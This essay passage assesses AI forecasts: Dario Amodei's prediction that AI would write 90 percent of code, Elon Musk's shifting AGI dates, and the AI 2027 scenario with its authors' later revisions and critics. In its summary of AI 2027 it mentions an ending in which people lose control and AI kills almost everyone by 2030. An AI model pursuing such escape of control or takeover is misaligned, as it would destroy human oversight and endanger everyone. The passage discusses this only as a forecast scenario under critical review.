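On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a forecast with a much shorter deadline than Hinton's. He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, whose president, Michael Froman, asked him whether AI would let people do far more or leave them idle on a basic income. Amodei said he had "a fair amount of concern" about jobs and used programming as his example. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), he describes a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and says, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He adds that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code".

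He also said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make them more productive as long as they had this work, but he thought AI would eventually take it over too.

The six months ended on 10 September 2025. Amodei had given a number and a period, so his forecast is easier to check than Simon's or Hinton's, but he did not say whose code he meant or what counts as writing it, and he gave no probability. In October 2025, the AI safety group Redwood Research published a critical assessment, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which takes the middle of his range as his median and infers that he thought the forecast had about a 65 percent chance of coming true within six months.

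### What Amodei said when the period ended

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. He complained that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

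In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei how much AI was speeding up programmers. Amodei said of his forecast, "That happened, at least at some places", and called AI writing 90 percent of lines "a very weak criterion". He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but it had been nearly eleven. His dating would move the deadline to the end of 2025.

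Amodei is right that he never predicted mass layoffs, since the transcript shows him saying that programmers would still be needed. He made the same point in October 2025, saying that a company where Claude writes 90 percent of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers" and perhaps more (*Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). But Redwood Research had counted code, not jobs, and found that the forecast had still failed.

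In his other replies, Amodei redefines the forecast by narrowing "the code" to code at Anthropic and some of its customers, and then to code on many of Anthropic's teams. Nothing in the transcript limits it this way. Froman had asked about employment in general, and an audience at a foreign policy institute is unlikely to have taken "the code" to mean one company's. Amodei may have been thinking of programmers who already used the best tools, and then slow adopters elsewhere would not count against him. Anthropic's own engineers are the best test of that reading.

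### Two readings and the figures for each

As the six months ended, the technology news site The Information read the forecast as covering all code and judged that it had failed. Its reporters asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share of production code would have to be about four times Claude's estimate for the forecast to be correct.

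| Code counted | Date | Share written by AI | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in production, all companies | September 2025 | 20–25% | Claude, from industry surveys |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research, an estimate |
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% | Google |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |

Google develops its own AI models and employs some of the world's best programmers, yet it reported only 75 percent seven months after the deadline. If Google had not reached 90 percent by then, the industry as a whole almost certainly hadn't either, so the forecast was wrong on the broad reading.

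It was also wrong on the narrow reading, though by less. Redwood Research based its estimate partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, and believed that AI wrote around 90 percent of merged lines on only a minority of teams. Anthropic's later figure supports this. If Claude had really been writing 90 percent of the company's merged code in October 2025, the share would have had to stay flat or fall over seven months in which the models improved. ("Over 80 percent" could in principle mean 90, but a company that had reached 90 would probably have said so.)

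Redwood Research expected the narrow forecast to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it. Anthropic was still reporting "over 80 percent" after about fourteen months, so Redwood's expectation may also have been slightly too early. Redwood estimated that the miss was a little more than twice as likely under its own view as under Amodei's, so the miss counts against him, but not heavily.

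Some engineers passed 90 percent much sooner. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had not written any code for more than two months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. By June it had been eight months, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*. But Cherny runs the tool, so he is about the most favorable case there is. The share also depends on the kind of code. Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of the startup Julius AI, told The Information that he would not be surprised if AI wrote or drafted 90 percent of front-end code, which produces the part of a website that people see, but he put the share much lower for the systems behind it.

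Amodei's twelve-month forecast was hard to prove wrong, because he said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code by then. Redwood Research points out that people often misquote this as a firm expectation.

### Lines written, lines merged and work done

Programmers write a lot of code that they use once and throw away, such as a script that renames some files. They merge other code, which means adding it to a shared code base. AI writes a larger share of the throwaway code. Redwood Research thought that, counting all useful code, including scripts run once, AI's share at Anthropic in October 2025 was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. Amodei could therefore have been nearly right about lines written but wrong about lines merged, which is what most people mean by how much code an engineer writes.

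Neither count measures how much work gets done. Suppose a programmer spends 30 percent of her time writing code and the rest planning, testing, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If AI does 90 percent of the writing without taking any of her time, it saves 27 percent of her day, and she works about 1.4 times as fast (1 / 0.73). If she spends a third of the saved time checking the AI's code, the figure drops to about 1.2. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit the gain from speeding up the others.

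AI's share of an engineer's code can also rise without any of her old work getting faster. If she still writes her usual 100 lines a day by hand and has AI produce 900 lines of charts and small tools that she would not otherwise have bothered to make, AI is writing 90 percent of her code. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90 percent of their code. A reader objected that good companies merge only code worth having, and expected at least a fourfold gain.

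Amodei's estimates vary widely. In October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he said that teams were roughly ten times as productive. A few months later he told Patel that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", and that the speedup had been perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. The later estimates seem to cover the company's progress as a whole, so they are not strictly comparable with the first. But by his own account, AI was making little difference to the company's overall pace at about the time his forecast fell due.

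Anthropic employees reported that Claude made them 20 to 40 percent faster, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Such estimates may be too high. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20 percent less productive. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous". He argued that a company under so much commercial pressure has no time for tools that only feel useful.

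### Musk's dates for AGI

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has given several dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as people can. He originally expected it by 2029, according to Azernews' *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*. In April 2024 he gave an earlier date in a livestreamed interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes one answer from the interview, and KSL's *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human* quotes another that allowed a little longer. The source for the next date, 2026, is weaker. Elon Musk Podcast, a show about him, reports in *Elon Musk Said AGI Would Arrive by 2025. Now He Says 2026*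 that he gave that date to xAI's staff.

Musk made at least three more forecasts in 2026. Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* reports the one he gave *The Economist* in July. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a persistent critic of AI companies' claims, reproduces one that Musk posted at the end of August. Jin's (2026) *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* reports a third, from September, when Musk replied to the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet had predicted in 2021 that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this too conservative and gave his own date. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* reports his announcement of 22 November.

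| Date said | Date predicted | Wording | What he said when it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | End of 2025 | AI "smarter than any one human" | Gave later dates |
| April 2024 | 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | AGI "probably next year, within two years" | Gave later dates |
| 2025 | 2026 | AGI could arrive (paraphrase) | In November 2026, that superintelligence "has arrived" |
| July 2026 | 2031 | AI better than people at any task (paraphrase) | Not yet due |
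| 31 August 2026 | End of 2027 | "anything digital" at "a superhuman level" | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | AI ahead of people in all fields (paraphrase) | Not yet due |
| 22 November 2026 | Already here | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | – |
| 30 November 2026 | None | Superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans in all fields" | – |

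Marcus says the forecast for 2025 did not come true. Musk's later dates suggest he agrees, since an AI smarter than any person should not need until the end of 2027 to do digital work at a superhuman level.

His position at the start of December 2026 is unclear. Within eight days he had announced that superintelligence was here and predicted that it would outperform people in the future. The two statements are compatible if he thinks superintelligence exists but nobody has yet applied it in every field.

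### A milestone that can mean several things

Chatbots in 2024 already knew about more subjects than any one person, but they made mistakes that a careful child would not. Whether they were "smarter than any one human" depends on whether the test is breadth of knowledge or avoiding such mistakes. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) notes that there is no agreed threshold for AGI or superintelligence. A forecaster who uses these terms can therefore choose the threshold after seeing what AI can do.

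Musk has both lowered and raised his own threshold. His August 2026 forecast excluded anything that requires "shaping atoms", so it wouldn't be wrong if robots still couldn't fix a pipe in 2027. About three weeks later he predicted that AI would surpass people in all fields, which seems to include physical work such as plumbing.

Two days after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. His post did not name a model or give evidence (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026), and a day later the proof was still unchecked (Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026). A correct proof would be a major achievement in mathematics, but it would not show that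 AI is ahead of people in other fields. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. LeCun's objection is a good argument against the September forecast but hardly counts against the August one.

The word "superintelligence" had also taken on a looser meaning. Kommersant reports that in late September President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", and that Musk welcomed the change. Musk wrote on the day of his announcement that SpaceX would be "using a lot of SI" in the future. If the word just means AI, superintelligence has existed for decades. Musk probably meant more than that, since he called it "unequivocal", but readers can no longer tell from the word alone.

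### Moving a date and explaining a miss

Hinton used the off-on-timing defense when he said he had been wrong by a factor of two or three. He mentioned the old date, admitted that it had failed and eventually gave a reason. Marcus accuses Musk of quietly moving his AGI forecast from 2025 to 2027 without doing any of this. Simply replacing the date is not a belief-system defense, because it doesn't explain why the forecast failed. A listener who had not heard the earlier forecast would not know there had been a miss.

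A forecaster who believes there is the same chance of a breakthrough every month can honestly keep naming dates equally far ahead. Musk's predicted date for AGI was nearly 21 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026. If he had given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in any 21-month period, that would have implied a 38 percent chance of no AGI in the 29 months between the two forecasts.

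But Musk gave a different reason in 2024, saying that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year and that software was improving too. On that view, progress accumulates and the remaining wait should shrink. At tenfold a year, the world would have had more than 50 times as much AI hardware by the end of 2025 as when he spoke. Either hardware grew more slowly than he said, or it grew that much and still wasn't enough. To explain his miss, Musk would have to say which, and his answer would affect how much anyone should trust his 2027 date.

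Musk defends his record in general terms in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, saying, "People don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass." This defense includes no dates, so nothing could show that he is wrong.

### Commercial incentives and inside knowledge

Marcus argues that Musk's forecasts are often wrong, and always in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. He sees no reason for Musk to stop as long as most journalists repeat the forecasts without checking his record. Redwood Research argues more mildly that Amodei has an incentive to suggest both that AI is progressing quickly and that his forecasts came true. It adds that Anthropic needs people to trust what it says about the dangers of AI, so exaggeration could seriously harm the company.

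The usual reply is that the heads of AI companies see unreleased models and internal data that their critics do not. Amodei's record gives this some support. Patel credits him with correctly predicting, about three years in advance, that people would find it hard to tell an AI from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Amodei also says he recognized in 2019, when many others doubted it, that AI would keep improving with more data and computing power.

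If inside knowledge influences these leaders' forecasts more than incentives do, their errors should be smaller than outsiders', with some forecasts too early and others too late, and they should be most accurate about their own companies. If incentives matter more, their forecasts should repeatedly be too early, and they should correct misunderstandings that hurt them more readily than ones that help them.

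These two misses fit the incentive explanation better. Amodei's prediction about code and Musk's 2025 date for AGI were both too early. An insider should know best how much of Anthropic's code AI writes, yet Redwood Research described the share more accurately from outside. Amodei repeatedly corrected the belief that he had predicted mass layoffs, but he did much less to correct headlines saying that AI wrote 90 percent of Anthropic's code.

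But sincere optimism would produce errors in the same direction. People who expect AI to progress quickly are more likely to start AI companies, so journalists are more likely to ask them for predictions. Amodei and Musk are also a poor sample, because they attracted attention partly for being wrong. Critics have incentives too, since a writer like Marcus has readers who expect him to be skeptical.

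Forecasters' own spending might help show whether they believe their forecasts or are using them to sell. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if he expected AI on the level of Nobel laureates within a year or two. Amodei said he was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt if he bought enough computing power for a trillion dollars of annual revenue and only 800 billion came in. His caution is consistent with believing his forecast, but it also means the company has not staked its survival on that forecast. Marcus says Musk never answered his two offers of a million-dollar bet, but a million dollars is so little to Musk that his silence does not mean much.

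Amodei's larger forecast will soon be tested too. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research gave this about a 6 percent chance and proposed counting the forecast as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI is obviously unable to do nearly all AI research, or nearly all the remote work in other sciences and office jobs. Amodei told Patel that his date was a hunch and that he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. Because he said this in advance, he can fairly repeat it in July 2027, but allowing him the full two years would mean that nobody could call him wrong until 2029.

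## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' revisions

Amodei's date for AI on the level of Nobel laureates, late 2026 or early 2027, falls just before the turning point of the best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*. Published in April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, a future in which AI learns to do AI research and surpasses people at everything by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable.

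At the start of December 2026, the dates for AI 2027's main prediction had not arrived, so nobody could call it a miss. But the authors had made many smaller predictions with earlier dates, and they had revised their forecasts for the main events several times.

### What the scenario predicts

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. Agent-2 raises the pace to three times the no-AI rate in January 2027, and China steals a copy the next month. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which writes better code than the best human programmers, much faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, yet progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still take time and the AI is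 still poor at choosing which ones to run. Later models overcome that weakness. In one of the story's two endings, people slow down and stay in control. In the other, they race on and AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

| Date in the scenario | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 74.5% |
| June 2025 | Leading company worth $500 billion | Reached by October 2025 |
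| End of 2025 | Leading company's revenue at $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalize its AI research | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| End of 2026 | Leading company's revenue at $55 billion a year | Probably exceeded by September |
| End of 2026 | Leading company worth $2.5 trillion | About $1.4 trillion sought in September |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | Not yet due |
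| September 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | Not yet due |
| End of 2027 | AI ahead of all humans at all tasks | Not yet due |

The outcomes for 2025 come from the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For 2026, Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion a year, and Reuters cited a Bloomberg report on the valuation OpenAI was seeking. In August the AI Futures Project conceded that the scenario's chapter on China in mid-2026 was "more of a miss". But it still thought the scenario was about right in predicting that the best Chinese models would be six months behind American ones, since one index put the gap at around four months.

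### The authors' medians

The authors have given dates for several easily confused milestones. A superhuman coder can do any programming task that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The automated coder, a milestone they adopted later, is slightly less demanding. It is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. They now use "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

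On the day of publication, Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the runaway improvement that starts once AI does AI research, had moved from 2027 to 2028. The rest of the team, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He gave no separate figures for Larsen, Dean or himself. A later Astral Codex Ten post gives a 25 percent chance that AGI, defined more loosely as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, will arrive by 2027.

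Kokotajlo and Lifland have published much more. The table combines the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) with the August update.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
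| July 2025 | – | 2033 | – | – |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026, overall change | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

(The April dates for AGI are approximate because the authors said only that they had moved about a year and a half earlier.)

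Lifland moved his date later in July 2025 after correcting errors in the team's model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. The dates moved earlier in April 2026, mainly because of a measure called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of programming tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability, such as 80 percent. Kokotajlo had thought that the time horizon doubled every five and a half months, and he now estimated that it doubled every four.

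He also reduced the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3) at four months each, so about six months of his year-and-a-half revision rests on his judgment of one model rather than on a measured trend.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about three years away in April 2025, nearly five years away in January 2026 and about three years away again in April 2026. The predicted date therefore moved roughly a year later over that period. Like Musk, Kokotajlo expects progress to build up, so he needed new evidence to justify the delay. Lifland's date for automated programming has hardly changed since publication, although his 2030 forecast was for the harder of the two milestones. In August he wrote that that forecast looked better than the December 2028 date from the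 team's 2025 model.

### Whether 2027 was ever a median

When newspapers reported in late 2025 and early 2026 that the authors had delayed their forecast, the authors replied that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. They added a note saying so to the scenario's website in November 2025. Their claim was true when the scenario was published. In its first footnote, preserved in a copy of the original page, they wrote that their medians were somewhat longer and that the scenario showed "something like our mode" (Kokotajlo and colleagues). Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about one future in five would go at least as fast.

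Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's own history, so the stronger claim that 2027 was never a median is false. He and his colleagues began the first draft in January 2024 and put AGI in 2027 because that was his median at the time. His median moved to 2028 two months before publication. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided it wasn't worth the work because the lessons would be the same. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors had tried to describe what they thought most likely, and that "we could debate" whether this meant the median or the mode.

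*AI 2027* itself also uses the word "median". It gives as "roughly our median guess" that AI would go from nearly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone during 2027, while allowing that this might happen up to five times more slowly or quickly. The guess is about how long that stage would last, not when it would start, a difference that a reader could easily miss in a passage headed by the year.

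Critics acknowledge the footnote but argue that the title and publicity conveyed much more certainty. They have a good case. The title contains a single year. In the website's introduction, the authors call the scenario their "best guess" and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". In the print version's introduction, they warn that much of the scenario is guesswork but never say that their medians were later. In January 2026 they admitted that they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

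Soon after publication, a sympathetic reviewer predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished the authors had said so more prominently. He pointed out that they had built the story by choosing the most plausible next event at each step, which leaves out wars, scandals and sudden laws. Each of these is unlikely, but at least one event like them will probably happen over three years, and such surprises can delay a technology by more than they can speed it up. When a reader later suggested a new title, one of the authors replied that renaming the scenario seemed to have significant downsides and would only repeat what they had been saying all along.

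Several newspapers also made the revision look larger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. By that comparison, Kokotajlo's forecast moved about three and a half years, from 2027 to the end of 2030, but his median had moved by about two and a half. Some mistook the default forecast on the project's website, which used Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's.

### Grading the first year

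In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, where 1 meant reality had kept up and 0.5 meant it had moved half as fast. For example, in the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best real model reached 74.5 percent. By simple division, that is 2.5 points out of 13, or a pace of about 0.2.

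They then averaged the results within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and combined the categories. Depending on the kind of average, progress had been 58 to 66 percent as fast as in the scenario, and they used 65 percent as the headline figure. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They rejected this method because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and they thought it was harder to predict how capable a model that computing power would produce. Their reason is sensible, and the method they chose made their scenario look less accurate than the alternative would have.

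In the scenario, the fast stage begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends in December 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's speed, it would begin after 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, in December 2027, and end in mid-2029. The authors moved these dates later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly from then on.

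Some of the grades depend on which curve counts as the authors' prediction. METR's 80 percent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the curve they showed in the scenario contained an error, and the time horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. They published both numbers. Readers in April 2025 had seen only the mistaken curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, while 1.04 is the better test of the theory behind it.

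Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Participants in a separate survey underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. They also expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, but the best model got 81. Faulty tests may explain part of that shortfall. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that models had often failed found faulty tests in at least 59 percent of them.

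In their August 2026 update, the authors raised their estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the averaging method. They used 75 percent for their projection, under which an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 65 percent because the authors had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had gone well.

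Their biggest error in the new grading was predicting that the public would care more about AI. The survey question they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. One reader objected that their impression came from the sort of people they met. An author agreed that, without other evidence, readers should trust the survey they had chosen over the team's impressions. He also suggested leaving the question out in future, arguing that public worry does not make AI improve faster. Leaving it out is reasonable when estimating how fast AI will improve, but the prediction about the public still failed.

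### How much AI speeds up programmers

The capability with the lowest grade was the speed-up that AI gives to AI software research. In the scenario, this speed-up reaches 1.9 times by the end of 2026. In February the authors thought reality was well behind the scenario, mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the beginning of the scenario.

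An invented example shows why this is awkward to grade. Suppose the authors had expected the speed-up to rise from 1.1 to 1.3 during the year, and now think it rose from 1.0 to 1.1. There was no progress along the planned path, because the year ended at 1.1, where the plan began. But the speed-up still rose by 0.1, half the expected gain, so the pace could also be graded as one half. The authors acknowledged in August that the idea of a pace fits this measure badly.

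The evidence is also poor. In METR's randomized trial, the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in coding. The speed-up for research as a whole would be much smaller, because experiments have to wait for computing power. A reader of the February grading thought the authors had scored this measure too low, given how much his own work had sped up. He noted that almost all the data except METR's was self-reported, and that individual estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30 to 700 percent.

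The disagreement became more important in August, when the authors made this speed-up their preferred basis for forecasting. Their simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when an automated coder arrives. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). The table repeats the calculation with two other starting points that he considered.

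| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lowest figure from a later METR study | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The dates span more than two and a half years only because they use different estimates of how useful AI already was. Kokotajlo treated the METR figure as roughly a lower bound, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in a study that might forbid them to use it. He assumed that Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains, but argued that a constant bias would not explain why their estimates kept rising.

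### Criticisms by titotal and FutureSearch

The most detailed attack on the 2025 model came in June of that year from a physicist who writes as titotal. One of his main targets was a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together fit into a limited period:

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

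The time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever it was at the start. Reaching a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 30 months from a horizon of 15 minutes and 36 months from a horizon of one second. Starting from a horizon 900 times shorter therefore delays the result by only about half a year, whereas with a constant doubling time of four months it would delay it by more than three years. In titotal's view, the authors had built the early date into the shape of the curve with little evidence for that shape. He also showed that the curve they had presented to the public did not come from their model, and that quite different curves could fit the same few data points.

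Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He and Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for them. They also revised the model, which made its median a year and a half later. They maintained their main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. In defense of the curve, they could point out that doubling times had already fallen from seven months to four, and that an AI able to do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon.

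That second argument supports a curve that eventually bends upwards, but it doesn't show when. By August 2026 the authors had moved closer to titotal's position. They acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in their time-horizon method: nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagreed strongly about how fast the trend would bend, which led to vastly different forecasts. They still used the method, but gave more weight to the speed-up in programming.

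FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the research behind the scenario but disagreed with its timing. It expected a superhuman coder in the early 2030s. Its forecasters thought AI would take longer to get from benchmark tasks to real engineering, which involves huge code bases and problems where nobody finds out for months whether a solution worked. They also thought companies might put profitable products ahead of automating their own research.

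The authors published FutureSearch's forecast next to their own and replied that every forecaster involved, including FutureSearch, had 2027 among the most likely years. Lifland also set his median later than his model's, partly because other approaches gave longer timelines. The fast growth in revenue since then does little to settle the dispute, because it would be expected if AI were becoming as capable as the scenario says, but also if companies were concentrating on what sells.

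### As fast as technically feasible

In August 2026 the authors made their forecasts conditional on AI progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", without, for example, a government slowing it down. They said they had been unclear about this before. Their supplementary material had implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, but in practice they had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite. They edited the material to match the new condition and announced the edit.

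In January they still described their main forecasts as being about "what will happen in the world", so the change made an unconditional forecast conditional, at least for some of them. It should also have made their dates slightly earlier, because it excludes the slow futures. This alone could explain some of the small shift in August.

An author whose date passes could use the condition to excuse the miss by saying that somebody slowed progress down. Suppose, for example, that the chance of an automated coder by mid-2028 is 50 percent if nobody slows AI down and 10 percent if somebody does, and that the chance of no slowdown is 70 percent. The unconditional chance is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 38 percent, so someone who reads "mid-2028" as a 50 percent chance in the real world will be too confident.

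This unmet-conditions defense would be stronger than most because the authors stated the condition before the date. But they have not said what would count as failing to meet it. OpenAI paused some of its training for weeks in 2026, so on a literal reading progress is already slower than technically feasible. A fair rule would allow a delay only as long as the slowdown that caused it, so a two-month pause could not excuse a forecast that was two years early. The condition also cannot be applied retroactively to the April 2025 scenario, which already includes government and company decisions that change the speed of AI progress and has a slowdown as one of its endings.

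### The revisions under the four tests

The authors pass the test of stating their reservation about the median in advance, because the footnote and Alexander's post appeared on the first day. The technical condition came 16 months later, but still before every date to which they now apply it.

It is less clear that the AI 2027 authors would accept the same defenses from a rival. Paying a critic for finding errors is a good sign, but Alexander was generous in judging Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing errors, including two events that Kokotajlo had expected too late. The scenario dated American controls on chip exports to mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. It also had AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022. A skeptic whose forecasts are two or three years too slow could ask for equal leniency. She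 could also add a condition of her own, for example that no government pays for a crash program, and the authors would have no grounds to object.

The AI 2027 forecasters do best on changing their probabilities. They delayed their dates in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, giving reasons each time and publishing the old numbers beside the new ones. Musk, by contrast, had only named new years. A forecaster protecting a favorite date would hardly have delayed it by two and a half years within nine months of publishing. The 2026 change is easier to suspect because it brought their dates closer to the scenario again, but the progress METR measured had in fact sped up.

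Their repaired view also makes new dated predictions, though some will be hard to check. No company has to choose between laying off its programmers and giving up AI, so a prediction about which it "would rather" do may well fail the clairvoyance test. The authors' numerical predictions are much easier to check. In February they said that one of their models, run at the scenario's speed, gives an 80 percent time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Their newer model requires about a year by then, so a result that is on pace by one model could be far behind by the other. They also warned that it would probably be hard to tell by the end of 2026 whether the fast stage would begin in 2027.

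## Forecasters who expected AI to advance more slowly than it did

Amodei and Musk gave dates that were too early, and AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than its authors later found. Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. A forecaster who says that something won't happen before 2035 can't say "not yet" if it happens in 2025, but she can still use most of the other defenses. For example, she can say that a surge in investment was a shock that brought it forward.

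### The 2022 tournament

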